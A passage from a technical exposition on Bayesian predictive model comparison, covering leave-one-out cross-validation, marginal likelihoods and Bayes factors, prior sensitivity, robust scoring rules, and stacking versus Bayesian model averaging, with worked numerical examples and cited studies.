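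n × (γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …)

where γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences k periods apart. The analyst divides the total difference by the square root of this quantity and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. For forecasts h periods ahead, the usual version includes covariances up to h − 1 periods apart, because forecasts made that close together are affected by some of the same later events.

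Suppose the 200 differences have a correlation of 0.5 one period apart, 0.25 two periods apart, and so on. The sum in brackets is then three times γ₀, and the standard error rises from 3.5 to 6.1. The 200 observations are only as informative as 67 independent ones.

The test assumes that the score differences behave the same way throughout the series. Forecasting forward in time makes this assumption less plausible, because each forecast uses more data than the one before. Sivula and colleagues expect the effect to be minor in long series but say it needs further research.

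### Why the best of many models looks better than it is

If an analyst compares many equally good models, some will score well by luck, and the model with the highest score will be one of them. Suppose the estimated differences from a baseline model are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. McLatchie and Vehtari approximate the best of K models' expected lead over the baseline by σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2K)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. They deliberately chose an approximation that is a little high.

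| Number of models | Expected lead of the best | With σ = 3.5 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67σ | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.64σ | 5.8 |
| 100 | 2.58σ | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.29σ | 11.5 |

A lead of 4.0 nats would be unremarkable for the best of ten such models.

They tested the formula on simulated data sets of 100 observations. The baseline had no predictors, and every other model had one. When all the predictors were useless, the best model's average lead over 100 repetitions closely matched the formula. They then made one predictor useful. With 100 models, choosing by LOO remained unsafe until that predictor's effect reached about 0.3, which explains 9 per cent of the variance. Knowing that effect exactly would raise the expected log score by about 4.7 nats over 100 observations.

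The bias can be larger than the apparent lead, because the chosen model may really be worse than the baseline. The calculation for similar models shows roughly how large the bias is. Among 99 useless predictors, the largest |Z| is typically about 2.7. LOO then puts the model with that predictor 2.6 nats ahead of the baseline when it is really 3.6 nats behind, which overstates the difference by about 6 nats.

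McLatchie and Vehtari correct for this in forward search, which adds the best remaining predictor at each step, by multiplying the expected lead by 1.5. They base this factor on a single published example, and a factor of 2 worked better in their own simulations with ordinary normal priors. A perfect negative correlation between estimate and truth, as in the running example, also implies a factor of 2.

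In *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, Piironen and Vehtari (2015) measured the bias in forward search by scoring the selected models on 1,000 new observations. They simulated 100 predictors, 15 of them relevant, and repeated the search on 50 data sets of each size. With 100 observations, 10-fold cross-validation greatly overstated the performance of the models it selected, which predicted about as badly as a model with no predictors, or worse. The bias was smaller with 400 observations but still visible, and no selection method beat Bayesian model averaging on average. The bias was also considerable in three of their real data sets, including one on colon cancer with 2,000 predictors and 62 observations.

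An analyst can estimate the chosen model's performance more fairly by repeating the whole search inside an outer layer of cross-validation, but as Gelman and colleagues note, this doesn't stop the search from choosing a poor model. Piironen and Vehtari found cross-validation much safer when another method had already ranked the predictors and they used cross-validation only to choose how many to keep. With 100 predictors, that means comparing 101 models, while a full forward search compares about 5,000.

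### When one observation decides the comparison

Suppose model A leads by 4.0 nats after 200 observations, and the next observation is an outlier that favours model B by 12.8 nats, the same margin by which an outcome of 6 favoured N(0, 4) over N(0, 1) earlier. Model B now leads by 8.8 nats, but the standard error has risen from 3.5 to 13.3, which gives the analyst reason not to trust the new ranking. If two models tie on every observation except one, the difference is exactly one standard error from zero.

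Choi, Spencer and Dey (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence*, propose replacing the log score with one that limits the effect of any single observation. Bregman divergences are a family of score divergences built from convex functions, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is one of them. Choi and colleagues concentrate on a subfamily with a parameter β. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, the score is

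(1/β) ∫ f(x)^β dx − f(y)^(β−1)/(β − 1)

where f is the forecast density and y the outcome. As β approaches 1, this becomes the log score, apart from a constant. At β = 2 it is equivalent to the quadratic score. For any β above 1, the penalty stays finite even if f(y) is zero.

The forecasts N(0, 1) and N(0, 4) illustrate the effect. The narrow forecast scores better when the outcome is 0, and the wide one scores better when it is 6. Under the log score, the narrow forecast needs 19 outcomes at 0 to offset one at 6. With β = 1.1 it needs 8, and with β = 2 it needs one.

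Choi and colleagues use the same score to fit the models. They multiply the prior by the exponential of minus the total score, which for the log score is Bayes' theorem. They then average the likelihood over the resulting distribution and score the forecasts by LOO. They prove that, under regularity conditions, the method eventually selects the model whose best-fitting distribution is closest to the truth under the chosen divergence. Changing β can therefore change which model the method selects, even with unlimited data.

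In their simulation, 80 per cent of the data came from N(0, 1) and 20 per cent from N(0, 100). The models were a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and a heavy-tailed t distribution centred at 3. As the sample grew, the t distribution increasingly scored better under the log score, while the normal increasingly scored better under the larger values of β. Neither result is a sampling accident, because the t distribution is centred in the wrong place for most of the data and the normal gives almost no probability to many of the outcomes in the other 20 per cent.

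They also compared models of how the growth rate of the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* depends on temperature, using 85 measurements. Under the log score, a model made of two straight lines scored 16.09 nats better than a smooth curve, with a standard error of 7.70. The smooth curve scored better for every β above 1 that they tried. The three most influential measurements accounted for 21 per cent of the total absolute difference under the log score and 5.3 per cent at β = 2. If all the measurements had contributed equally, those three would have accounted for 3.5 per cent. So even when a difference exceeds two standard errors, which model scores better can depend on the choice of score.

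Their last example does depend on one observation. The data were the positions of 625 cuts and other marks of wear on five shoe soles, from a synthetic version of a forensic database. Two of the four models assumed that marks occur only where the sole touches the ground and gave practically zero probability to marks anywhere else, but one mark was outside that area. Under the log score, this mark accounted for most of the absolute difference between the two leading models, and the models without the assumption scored better. For every β above 1, the models with the assumption scored better.

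Here the log score revealed a real mistake, since a mark that the models treated as practically impossible did occur. Giving such marks a small but realistic probability would correct the mistake and might also change the log-score ranking. When the models can't be corrected this way, Choi and colleagues recommend reporting results for several values of β, including 1, and treating a change in ranking as a sign that the result depends on the choice of score. They add that methods for estimating the uncertainty of these comparisons are still less developed than those for the log score.

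## How much of the score comes from the prior?

Leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) scores a model fitted to all but one of the observations, when the prior usually has little effect on the forecasts. Bayesian model averaging instead weights each model by its marginal likelihood. The log marginal likelihood is also a log score, but it includes forecasts made from few or no observations, which depend heavily on the prior.

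### The marginal likelihood as a running total

The factorisation that limits how far BMA can fall behind its best model is easy to derive. Take two observations that are independent given the parameters θ. The forecast of the second one is

p(y₂ | y₁) = ∫ p(y₂ | θ) p(θ | y₁) dθ, where p(θ | y₁) = p(y₁ | θ) p(θ) / p(y₁)

Multiplying both sides by p(y₁) cancels the denominator and leaves ∫ p(y₁ | θ) p(y₂ | θ) p(θ) dθ, which is the marginal likelihood of the two observations together. Repeating this step for each later observation and taking logarithms gives

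−log p(y₁, …, yₙ) = −log p(y₁) − log p(y₂ | y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every term on the right is the log score of a one-step-ahead forecast. Minus the log marginal likelihood is therefore the total score in Dawid's prequential approach. For the four measurements in the running example, the terms are:

| Measurement | Free-mean forecast | Free-mean log score | Fixed-mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|
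| 0.1 | N(0, 2) | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | N(0.05, 1.5) | 1.19 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | N(0.2, 1.33) | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| 1.7 | N(0.375, 1.25) | 1.73 | 2.36 |
| Total | | 5.44 | 5.66 |

The free-mean model is 0.49 nats behind after two measurements because its early forecasts are wide and the outcomes are close to zero. It moves ahead only at the last measurement, by 0.22 nats.

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods, so its log is the difference between two total log scores. Here the Bayes factor is e^0.22, or 1.25, which gives the free-mean model its weight of 0.55. Gneiting and Raftery credit the log-score interpretation to Good, who called the log Bayes factor the weight of evidence. They add that the comparison works for any two sets of probability forecasts, whether or not a parametric model produced them.

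The total log score doesn't depend on the order of the data. If the four measurements arrive in reverse, the individual log scores change but still add up to 5.44. The total CRPS does depend on the order, and for the free-mean model it is 1.94 in the original order and 2.08 in reverse. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that for a model that learns by Bayes' theorem, the log score is the only score in the class they consider whose total never depends on how the analyst orders or groups the data. The idea behind the proof is that if the parameter is known, the value given to two observations together must be the product of their separate values, and only the likelihood (or a power of it) multiplies this way.

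### Cross-validation with every amount of training data

Fong and Holmes use this freedom of order to connect the marginal likelihood to cross-validation. Imagine writing out the sequence of forecasts for every possible ordering of n observations. Every sequence has the same total, so the average over all orderings has that total as well. Now look at one position in the sequence, say the third. Across all the orderings, the third forecast uses every possible pair of observations for training and every remaining observation as the target, equally often. Its average is therefore the average score when the analyst hides all but two of the observations. Adding up the positions gives

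log p(y₁, …, yₙ) = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n)

where S(p) is the average log predictive density of a hidden observation over all the ways to hide p of the n observations. S(1) is the LOO elpd divided by n. S(n) hides everything, so its forecasts come from the prior alone.

The table shows this for the running example, with signs flipped so that lower is better. It also includes a second version of the free-mean model, in which the prior on μ has variance 10,000 instead of 1.

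| Measurements used for training | Free mean, prior variance 1 | Free mean, prior variance 10,000 | Fixed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.265 | 1.296 | 1.414 |
| 2 | 1.298 | 1.355 | 1.414 |
| 1 | 1.360 | 1.499 | 1.414 |
| 0 | 1.513 | 5.524 | 1.414 |
| Total | 5.436 | 9.674 | 5.656 |

The LOO score is four times the top row, while the marginal likelihood is the sum of the whole column. With 100 observations there are about 10³⁰ possible sets to hide, and one integral gives the sum over all of them.

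Others have reached the same identity. In 2005, Gneiting and Raftery proposed "random-fold" cross-validation, in which the analyst draws the size of the training set at random from 0 to n − 1. The expected total score is exactly the log marginal likelihood. Porta Mana's *A relation between log-likelihood and cross-validation log-scores* (2019) derives the identity independently by splitting off one observation at a time.

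### A wider prior and a different winner

Widening the prior variance to 10,000 changes the posterior for μ from N(0.64, 0.2) to N(0.80, 0.25). The forecast for the fifth measurement becomes N(0.80, 1.25), which scores 1.05 when the outcome is 1, slightly better than the original forecast's 1.06. The free-mean model still beats the fixed-mean model under LOO, by 0.47 nats instead of 0.59. Yet the free-mean model's BMA weight falls from 0.55 to 0.02. The averaged forecast is then almost the same as the fixed-mean forecast, and its score on the fifth measurement worsens from 1.21 to 1.41.

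Almost all of the penalty comes from the bottom row of the table. A forecast of N(0, 10,001) spreads its probability over hundreds of units, so it gives a low density to any particular value.

The size of the drop is easy to predict when there are enough data. Only parameter values near the estimate contribute much to the marginal likelihood. Raising the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 100 divides the prior density near the estimate by about 100, so it divides the marginal likelihood by about 100 too. The log marginal likelihood falls by ln(100), which is half of ln(10,000), or 4.61 nats. (In the example it falls by 4.24, because with four measurements the narrower prior still had some influence of its own.)

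Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, describe the same effect with a rough formula. The marginal likelihood is about equal to the likelihood at the best parameter value times the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. The ratio of the widths is called the Occam factor, after Occam's razor, because it penalizes a model whose prior covers many possibilities that the data then rule out. With the wide prior, the Occam factor is 0.5/100 = 0.005. At its best-fitting mean, the free-mean model makes the data 3.6 times as probable as the fixed-mean model does, so the formula gives a Bayes factor of 3.6 × 0.005 = 0.018.

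Fong and Holmes demonstrated the problem in a regression with 100 simulated observations. The true model was a straight line with an intercept of 1, a slope of 0.5 and a known noise variance of 1. They compared it with a constant and a quadratic curve, and gave the coefficients other than the intercept a prior variance of 0.1, 1 or 10,000. For the two larger variances, the table shows the log marginal likelihoods and the scores when the first 10 observations are used only for training. Fong and Holmes averaged these scores over a million random splits and rescaled them to 100 observations. Higher values are better.

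| Model | Marginal likelihood, variance 1 | Marginal likelihood, variance 10,000 | After training, variance 1 | After training, variance 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −158.82 | −158.82 | −153.80 | −153.80 |
| Straight line (true) | −156.26 | −160.81 | −150.77 | −150.91 |
| Quadratic | −157.80 | −166.93 | −151.90 | −152.30 |

The wide prior lowers the straight line's log marginal likelihood by 4.55 nats and the quadratic's by 9.13, close to the predicted 4.61 per coefficient. The straight line is the true model, and the wide prior turns its lead of 2.56 nats over the constant into a deficit of 1.99. After 10 training observations, the same change of prior lowers the true model's score by only 0.14 nats. The intercept had a prior variance of 10,000 throughout, but the effect cancels in the comparison because all three models share the intercept. Mattei notes that analysts can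 even use improper priors for such shared parameters.

Fong and Holmes found the same pattern in real data on diabetes among 332 Pima Indians. They tested whether a measure of family history improved a model that already included blood glucose and blood pressure. With one standard prior, the larger model led by 1.07 nats, which they call strong evidence, although it is a Bayes factor of only 2.9. Multiplying the prior variance by 10 put the larger model 0.05 nats behind. The posterior for the family-history coefficient looked the same under both priors, and with a training phase, the larger model's lead was also similar under both (1.50 and 1.36 nats).

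### Lindley's paradox

A large data set doesn't remove the problem. Suppose 10,000 measurements with variance 1 average 0.025. That is 2.5 standard errors from zero, so a significance test rejects a mean of zero with a p-value of 0.012. But with a prior variance of only 1 and equal prior probabilities for the two models, the fixed-mean model has a posterior probability of 81 per cent. Dennis Lindley popularized this conflict in 1957, and Mattei points out that Harold Jeffreys had described it in 1939.

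For a sample mean Z standard errors from zero and a prior variance v, the free-mean model's lead in log marginal likelihood is

½ Z² × nv/(1 + nv) − ½ log(1 + nv)

The first part is the improvement in fit, 3.1 nats here. The second is the penalty for learning μ from a prior that covered a much wider range, 4.6 nats. The LOO score includes almost none of that penalty and is about 2.1 nats higher for the free-mean model. If the true mean is 0.025, the two methods will eventually agree, because the improvement in fit grows in proportion to n, while the penalty grows only with log n.

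The formula also shows why more data reduce the prior's effect on the posterior but not on the Bayes factor. Multiplying v by 10,000 lowers the score by about 4.6 nats whether n is a hundred or a million. In *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, Steel (2017) warns applied economists that BMA weights are typically quite sensitive to the prior, while estimates within a given model usually are not, and that the sensitivity of the weights does not vanish as the sample grows. This sensitivity matters less when the models forecast very differently, since their scores then differ by far more than 4.6 nats in a large sample.

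### Are the early forecasts a fair test?

In one sense the wide prior deserves its bad score, because it gave a probability of less than 1 per cent to a first measurement between −1 and 1. An analyst who expected a value of that size knew something that the prior left out. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Rejoinder*, defend the marginal likelihood along these lines. In their field, mathematical psychology, parameters often represent psychological quantities, and a prior can express existing theories about them. They also point out that users of LOO accept forecasts from posteriors, and a prior may itself be the posterior from an earlier experiment.

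Lotfi and colleagues cite an example from physics. In the early twentieth century, astronomers could explain the irregularities in Mercury's orbit by an undiscovered planet, orbital debris, a change to Newton's law of gravity or general relativity. The first three could be adjusted to fit many possible orbits. General relativity allowed very little adjustment and still matched the observed orbit, so it has the highest marginal likelihood. A score computed after fitting each theory to the orbit would have removed most of that advantage.

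The case against penalizing a model for its prior is that many priors don't express a theory. Analysts often choose a standard deviation of 100 to keep the prior from influencing the posterior, and would have been just as happy with 1,000. Choosing 1,000 would worsen the score by another 2.3 nats without noticeably changing any forecast after the first. Fong and Holmes think it may be inappropriate to penalize a model for the analyst's ability to specify a prior. They also object to the weight that the marginal likelihood puts on very small training sets, since a tenth of its terms come from forecasts that use, on average, less than 5 per cent of the data.

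Poor early forecasts can keep a model's total score behind another's long after its forecasts have become better. Suppose the measurements come from N(0.5, 1) and the prior variance is 10,000. The free-mean model forecasts better on average than the fixed-mean model from the fifth measurement on, but its expected total score stays behind until the 49th. With a prior variance of 1, its expected total score moves ahead at the fifth. An analyst with 30 measurements and the wide prior would therefore tend to choose the fixed-mean model, even though it is worse at forecasting the 31st.

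Lotfi and colleagues argue that the two sides are answering different questions. The marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were under the prior, which is what scientists need when they compare fixed hypotheses. Someone who wants to use a fitted model needs to know how well its posterior will predict new data. Machine learning researchers had been using the marginal likelihood to choose between neural network designs, and Lotfi and colleagues report cases where a higher marginal likelihood went with worse predictions.

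Their "partial remedy" is the conditional marginal likelihood. The analyst picks a number m, fits the model to the first m observations and scores the rest:

log p(yₘ₊₁, …, yₙ | y₁, …, yₘ)

This is the running total with its first m terms removed. They report that it tracked performance on new data more closely than the full marginal likelihood did, and that it worked well for tuning large numbers of settings. Fong and Holmes's score with a training phase averages this quantity over all possible training sets of size m. Both are closely related to the intrinsic Bayes factor, which James Berger and Luis Pericchi proposed in 1996 and which uses the smallest training set that gives a proper posterior.

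The analyst still has to choose m. Fong and Holmes suggest a tenth or half of the data, or ten observations per parameter if that is less than a tenth. A longer training phase also makes it harder to detect unnecessary parameters. With the wide prior, the true straight line's lead over the quadratic fell from 1.39 nats after 10 training observations to 0.40 after 50 and 0.18 after 90. An unlucky split can also distort the average. If the outcomes are zeros and ones and a training set is almost all zeros, the model will forecast a remainder full of ones very badly. Fong and Holmes therefore suggest a median or a trimmed mean as a more stable alternative.

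Training does not guarantee that the prior stops mattering, either. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* warns that LOO can fail when priors are weak and data are sparse. For example, if a model has a separate mean for each hospital and one hospital has a single patient, the forecast for that patient when left out depends on the prior alone. A prior variance of 10,000 instead of 1 would lower the log score by about 4.3 nats for an outcome near zero, however many patients the other hospitals have.

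Gronau and Wagenmakers recommend varying the prior over the range that the analyst would defend, which is a sensible way to use the full marginal likelihood. In the running example, prior standard deviations from 0.5 to 2 give the free-mean model a weight between 0.45 and 0.58. No normal prior centred at zero could raise the weight above 0.58, but a wide enough one could bring it arbitrarily close to zero. A weight of 0.02 here would therefore reflect the prior, since the four measurements provide little evidence for either model. Fong and Holmes also suggest reporting the early and late parts of the score separately, treating the early part as an evaluation of the prior and comparing models only on the late part.

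### Can LOO support a true simple model?

LOO may penalize models with vague priors too little, even if the marginal likelihood penalizes them too much. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, tested LOO on the old problem of how much support n black ravens give to the law that all ravens are black. Under the law, each raven is black with probability 1. The rival model has an unknown proportion of black ravens, with a uniform prior from 0 to 1.

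After n − 1 black ravens, the rival gives the next one a probability of n/(n + 1). LOO uses this forecast n times, so the law's lead is n × log(1 + 1/n). That is 0.69 nats for one raven and 0.995 for a hundred, and it never exceeds 1. Each forecast's shortfall shrinks like 1/n, which exactly offsets the growing number of forecasts. The marginal likelihood adds up the shortfalls from every stage of learning instead:

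log(2/1) + log(3/2) + … + log((n + 1)/n) = log(n + 1)

A hundred black ravens therefore give a Bayes factor of 101 in favour of the law, and the factor grows without limit.

Gronau and Wagenmakers converted the LOO scores into model weights in the same way that BMA converts marginal likelihoods. A lead of 1 nat gives the law a weight of 0.73, even after infinitely many black ravens. The limit also depends on the prior. Under the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, which puts more probability near 0 and 1, the law's lead falls from 0.69 nats after one raven towards 0.5, so each additional black raven reduces the support for the law. Gronau and Wagenmakers found the same limit of 1 nat for a normal mean, using data whose sample mean is exactly zero, which is the most favourable case for the fixed-mean model. Over random data sets with a true mean of zero, that model's average lead under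 LOO is half a nat.

Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, replied that this property is well known and essentially unimportant. The larger model contains the smaller one, and as data accumulate its posterior concentrates on the value the smaller model assumes. The two models then make practically the same forecasts, so the choice between them hardly matters. In that case, Vehtari and colleagues typically prefer the larger model, provided it has passed its checks, because it is less likely to understate the uncertainty. They also doubt that the true model is ever among the candidates in real applications. They add that even when it is, BMA may do worse than LOO in small or moderate samples.

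They also objected to the weights. They recommended accounting for the uncertainty in the LOO difference and, for combining models, using stacking, which chooses the mixture weights that give the best score on left-out data. In the raven example, stacking gives the law a weight of 1 for any number of ravens, because the law forecasts each one better. Gronau and Wagenmakers found this no more reassuring, and questioned whether two white swans should be enough to establish that all swans are white.

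In a more striking example, their rejoinder splits the possible values of a success probability into three ranges, below 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.75, and above 0.75, and treats each range as a separate model. With 10 successes in 20 trials, the middle model has a posterior probability of 99 per cent, but its stacking weight is zero. An equal mixture of the two outer models gives each left-out outcome a probability of 0.498, compared with 0.479 for the middle model. The mixture's forecast for the next trial is sensible, but anyone who read its weights as evidence would conclude that the success probability is not near one half.

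Vehtari and colleagues concede that LOO can fail when a parameter is near the limit of its possible values, because it treats the observed data as a stand-in for future data. If 99.9 per cent of ravens are black, a sample of 100 will be entirely black about nine times in ten, and LOO will then favour a law that gives the first white raven a probability of zero. They also describe LOO's difficulty in separating similar models as a drawback of not trusting any model to describe future data.

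Gronau and Wagenmakers add that participants in an experiment arrive one after another, so LOO uses the future to predict the past. This argument is less convincing, because the marginal likelihood is the same whatever order the data arrive in. The direction of time therefore can't explain why it disagrees with LOO. They disagree because the marginal likelihood also includes forecasts made from small training sets.

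The rest of the dispute is largely about aims. A forecaster loses very little by keeping a parameter that turns out to be close to zero, but a psychologist who wants to claim that a manipulation has no effect needs a measure of support that can keep growing as data accumulate. The marginal likelihood provides one and LOO doesn't, though the support grows slowly. For a normal mean, if 100 measurements average exactly zero, the Bayes factor in favor of no effect is about 10 with a prior variance of 1 and about 100 with a prior variance of 100.

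### Priors that have no scale

The difficulty becomes worse when the prior is improper, meaning that its density doesn't integrate to a finite number. A flat prior on μ has the same density c everywhere on the real line. Any positive c expresses the same lack of preference, and c cancels from the posterior, so analysts can estimate μ without choosing c. But c doesn't cancel from the marginal likelihood. In the running example, the free-mean model gives the observed average of 0.8 a "density" of c, compared with 0.222 for the fixed-mean model. The Bayes factor is c/0.222, which can be any positive number depending on the choice of c.

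An intrinsic Bayes factor avoids this by spending some data on training. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, keep the improper prior and change the score. The constant c enters the log score as −log c, which has a slope of zero as a function of the outcome. A score built only from the slope and curvature of the log density therefore doesn't depend on c. The simplest such score is the Hyvärinen score, which for a single outcome is

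H(f, y) = 2 (log f)″(y) + [(log f)′(y)]²

For a normal forecast N(m, v), this equals [(y − m)² − 2v]/v². Lower values are better, and the score is proper under mild conditions on the density.

A completely flat forecast has a Hyvärinen score of zero, whatever the value of c, so vagueness can worsen the score by only a limited amount. With a prior variance of 1, the fixed-mean model's total over the four measurements is 0.10 better than the free-mean model's. As the prior widens, this lead grows and levels off at 1.22. Under the log score, it would grow without limit.

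However, the result depends on how the analyst applies the score. Dawid and Musio first applied it once, to the joint density of all the data. For regressions with flat priors and the same known variance, this is equivalent to the Akaike information criterion, an older method that adds a fixed penalty for each parameter. Applied this way, the score would, like LOO, keep choosing the free-mean model in 16 per cent of data sets when the true mean is zero.

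They therefore recommend scoring the one-step-ahead forecasts and adding up the results. When both models contain the truth, the total favours the one with fewer parameters by an amount that grows with log n, so the simpler model eventually scores better. This brings back the problem of the first forecast, which can't be made in the ordinary way from a flat prior. In the example, the free-mean model is ahead by 0.77 if the comparison starts at the second measurement. If the fixed-mean model's score for the first measurement is also counted, that model is ahead by 1.22, although one such term hardly matters in a long series.

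Dawid and Musio's totals, unlike total log scores, depend on the order of the data, and the analyst can't convert them into posterior probabilities by Bayes' theorem. The Hyvärinen score also needs a smooth density, so in this form it can't score counts or yes-or-no outcomes. Other scores are also unaffected by c. Dawid and Musio see no clear theoretical reason to prefer any one of these scores, and they chose the Hyvärinen score because it is the simplest.

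## What happens to Bayesian averaging when every candidate model is wrong?

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) weights each model by the probability that it is true, assuming that one of the models on the list is. In 1994, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith sorted modelling problems by whether this assumption holds. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, describe the three classes as follows, where M stands for the list of models:

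- In an M-closed problem, the true model is on the list, but the analyst doesn't know which one it is.
- In an M-complete problem, the true model exists but is not on the list. The analyst has it in mind but uses simpler models because they are easier to compute or explain.
- In an M-open problem, the true model is not on the list and the analyst cannot write it down, perhaps for lack of time, knowledge or computing power.

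Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, define M-open more strictly, as problems where nobody can conceive of a true model. BMA is guaranteed to have the best expected log score only in M-closed problems, and only on average over the prior.

### Two wrong models of a fair coin

Suppose a coin is fair, but an analyst's two candidate models, which have equal prior probabilities, give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 model by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If 1,000 flips give 516 heads and 484 tails, the odds are 1.5³², or about 430,000 to 1. BMA therefore forecasts heads with a probability of almost exactly 0.6.

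Getting 516 heads in 1,000 flips is ordinary, since it is only one standard deviation above 500. With 484 heads, the odds would have favoured the other model just as strongly. One model has a posterior probability above 99 per cent in about 73 per cent of sequences after 1,000 flips, and in about 99 per cent after a million. The favoured model also keeps changing, because the lead of heads over tails repeatedly returns to zero.

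The expected log score of either model is 0.714 nats per flip. An equal mixture of the two models assigns heads its true probability of 0.5 and scores 0.693. If the analyst had updated the BMA weights after each of the 1,000 flips, the total score would have been 707.8, compared with 693.1 for the equal mixture. That total is only 0.69 nats worse than the better model's, as BMA's worst-case guarantee requires, but 14.6 nats worse than that of the equal mixture, which was available from the start.

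The difference comes from the order of multiplying and averaging. If f₁ and f₂ are the two models' forecasts, BMA with equal prior probabilities gives the whole sequence the probability

½ f₁(y₁) × … × f₁(yₙ) + ½ f₂(y₁) × … × f₂(yₙ)

This describes a world in which one of the models produced every flip. The equal mixture multiplies the averages instead:

[½ f₁(y₁) + ½ f₂(y₁)] × … × [½ f₁(yₙ) + ½ f₂(yₙ)]

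Here a fresh draw decides which model produces each flip. BMA never considers this possibility, so no amount of data can lead it there.

When one model is closer to the truth than the others, BMA eventually puts nearly all its weight on that model. With each observation, the log odds in favour of the closer of two models grow on average by the difference between their divergences from the truth. If the coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, the divergences are 0.0166 nats for the 0.6 model and 0.0247 for the 0.4 model. The difference of 0.0081 adds up to about 81 nats after 10,000 flips. A mixture with a weight of 0.55 on the 0.6 model would have zero divergence.

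A posterior over parameters concentrates in the same way. Suppose half the measurements in the running example come from N(−2, 1) and half from N(2, 1), while the free-mean model still assumes a single mean μ. Its posterior variance is 1/(n + 1) whatever the data are, so after 1,000 measurements the posterior is tightly concentrated near 0. The forecast is then almost N(0, 1), with an expected log score of 3.42. Averaging the same likelihood equally over μ = −2 and μ = 2 would reproduce the true distribution, with an expected log score of 2.05.

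### Stacking

Stacking chooses the mixture directly. David Wolpert introduced it in 1992 to combine point predictions, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole forecast distributions. With the log score, the weights minimise

−(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | rest, model k)

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. The densities come from leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO). The function is convex in the weights, so a standard optimiser can find the minimum. Any other proper score can replace the logarithm.

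In the coin example, a weight of w on the 0.6 model gives heads a probability of 0.4 + 0.2w. For 516 heads in 1,000 tosses, the best-fitting weight is w = 0.58, which gives a forecast of 0.516 and an expected log score of 0.694.

In 2011, the econometricians John Geweke and Gianni Amisano proposed a similar method, optimal prediction pools, in which the weights are chosen to give the best total log score. They worked with time series, so they scored one-step-ahead forecasts like Dawid's.

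Le and Clarke give stacking a Bayesian justification. For squared error, absolute error and the log score, they prove that the average leave-one-out loss of a fixed combination of models approaches its posterior expected loss as the data grow. The proof assumes an M-complete problem and some regularity conditions. In a large sample, stacking therefore gives weights close to those a Bayesian with access to the true model would choose. The argument doesn't cover strictly M-open problems, which have no true distribution to take an expectation over.

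### How well does stacking forecast?

In the simplest simulation by Yao and colleagues, the data came from N(3.4, 1) and the eight candidates were N(1, 1), N(2, 1) and so on up to N(8, 1). As the sample grew, BMA put all its weight on N(3, 1), which has a divergence of 0.08 nats, compared with only 0.011 for the best mixture of N(3, 1) and N(4, 1). Over 500 repetitions, stacking had a better average log score than BMA except in very small samples.

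They then fixed the sample size at 15 and added more copies of N(4, 1) to the list. Each copy has its own share of prior probability, so BMA put more total weight on N(4, 1) and its forecasts got worse. Stacking's forecast stayed the same because the copies didn't add any mixtures that it couldn't already form.

The next simulation was a regression on 15 predictors, all with weak effects. When each candidate model used a single predictor, stacking had the best log score of seven methods. In a second version, the candidates used the first predictor, the first two, and so on up to all 15, so one candidate was the true model. Most methods gave the true model all the weight in large samples, but BMA did not, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the priors on the coefficients. BMA should find the true model with enough data, but an analyst may not have that much. Stacking was unstable in the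 smallest samples. The LOO estimates it relies on were poor when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter.

One could also fit a mixture model, which estimates the weights and the parameters of all the candidates together. In simulations with three candidate regressions and 4 to 50 observations, the mixture model predicted worse than stacking and took about 30 times as long.

The real examples are weaker evidence because neither includes a score on new data. In one, Yao and colleagues averaged 48 regressions of US Senate election results, with 94 observations. Two highly correlated predictors represented rival theories, one that voters prefer the candidate closest to their own position and the other that they prefer a candidate on their side of the neutral point. Stacking gave almost no weight to any regression that used closeness. The estimated effect of closeness was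 also small under BMA, with an average coefficient of −0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.95 in one version of the data.

The other example covered 3,020 households in Bangladesh whose wells contained unsafe levels of arsenic. Eight models predicted whether a household would switch to a safer well. Stacking gave most of the weight to a model with flexible curves for distance and arsenic level, and 0.09 to a plain logistic regression, which is a special case of the flexible model. At very short distances, the flexible model predicted that households would be less likely to switch as the safe well got further away. Yao and colleagues attributed this to the tendency of such curves to fluctuate near the edge of the data. Mixing in the simpler model slightly flattened this part of the curve.

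A mixture can also be the wrong way to combine models. Le and Clarke give an example where the outcome is the sum of two effects and each model includes one of them. If the two predictors are orthogonal, stacking the point predictions with weights that add up to one gives each model a weight of ½, so the combined prediction is half as large as it should be. The correct weights are 1 and 1, and Le and Clarke allow them for point predictions by dropping the requirement that weights add up to one. A mixture of distributions must keep that requirement, so the analyst has to build a model with both predictors instead.

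### Scoring the average instead of averaging the scores

Stacking works on a list of models, but a single model with unknown parameters has the same problem. One response is to change the score used in the update. In *Focused Bayesian Prediction*, Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier (2020) multiply the prior by the exponential of minus a constant times the total score, using a score the analyst chooses to suit the application. The result is called a Gibbs posterior, and Choi and colleagues used one to limit the effect of outliers. A Gibbs posterior still concentrates on one parameter value, but that value now gives the forecast with the best expected score under the chosen rule.

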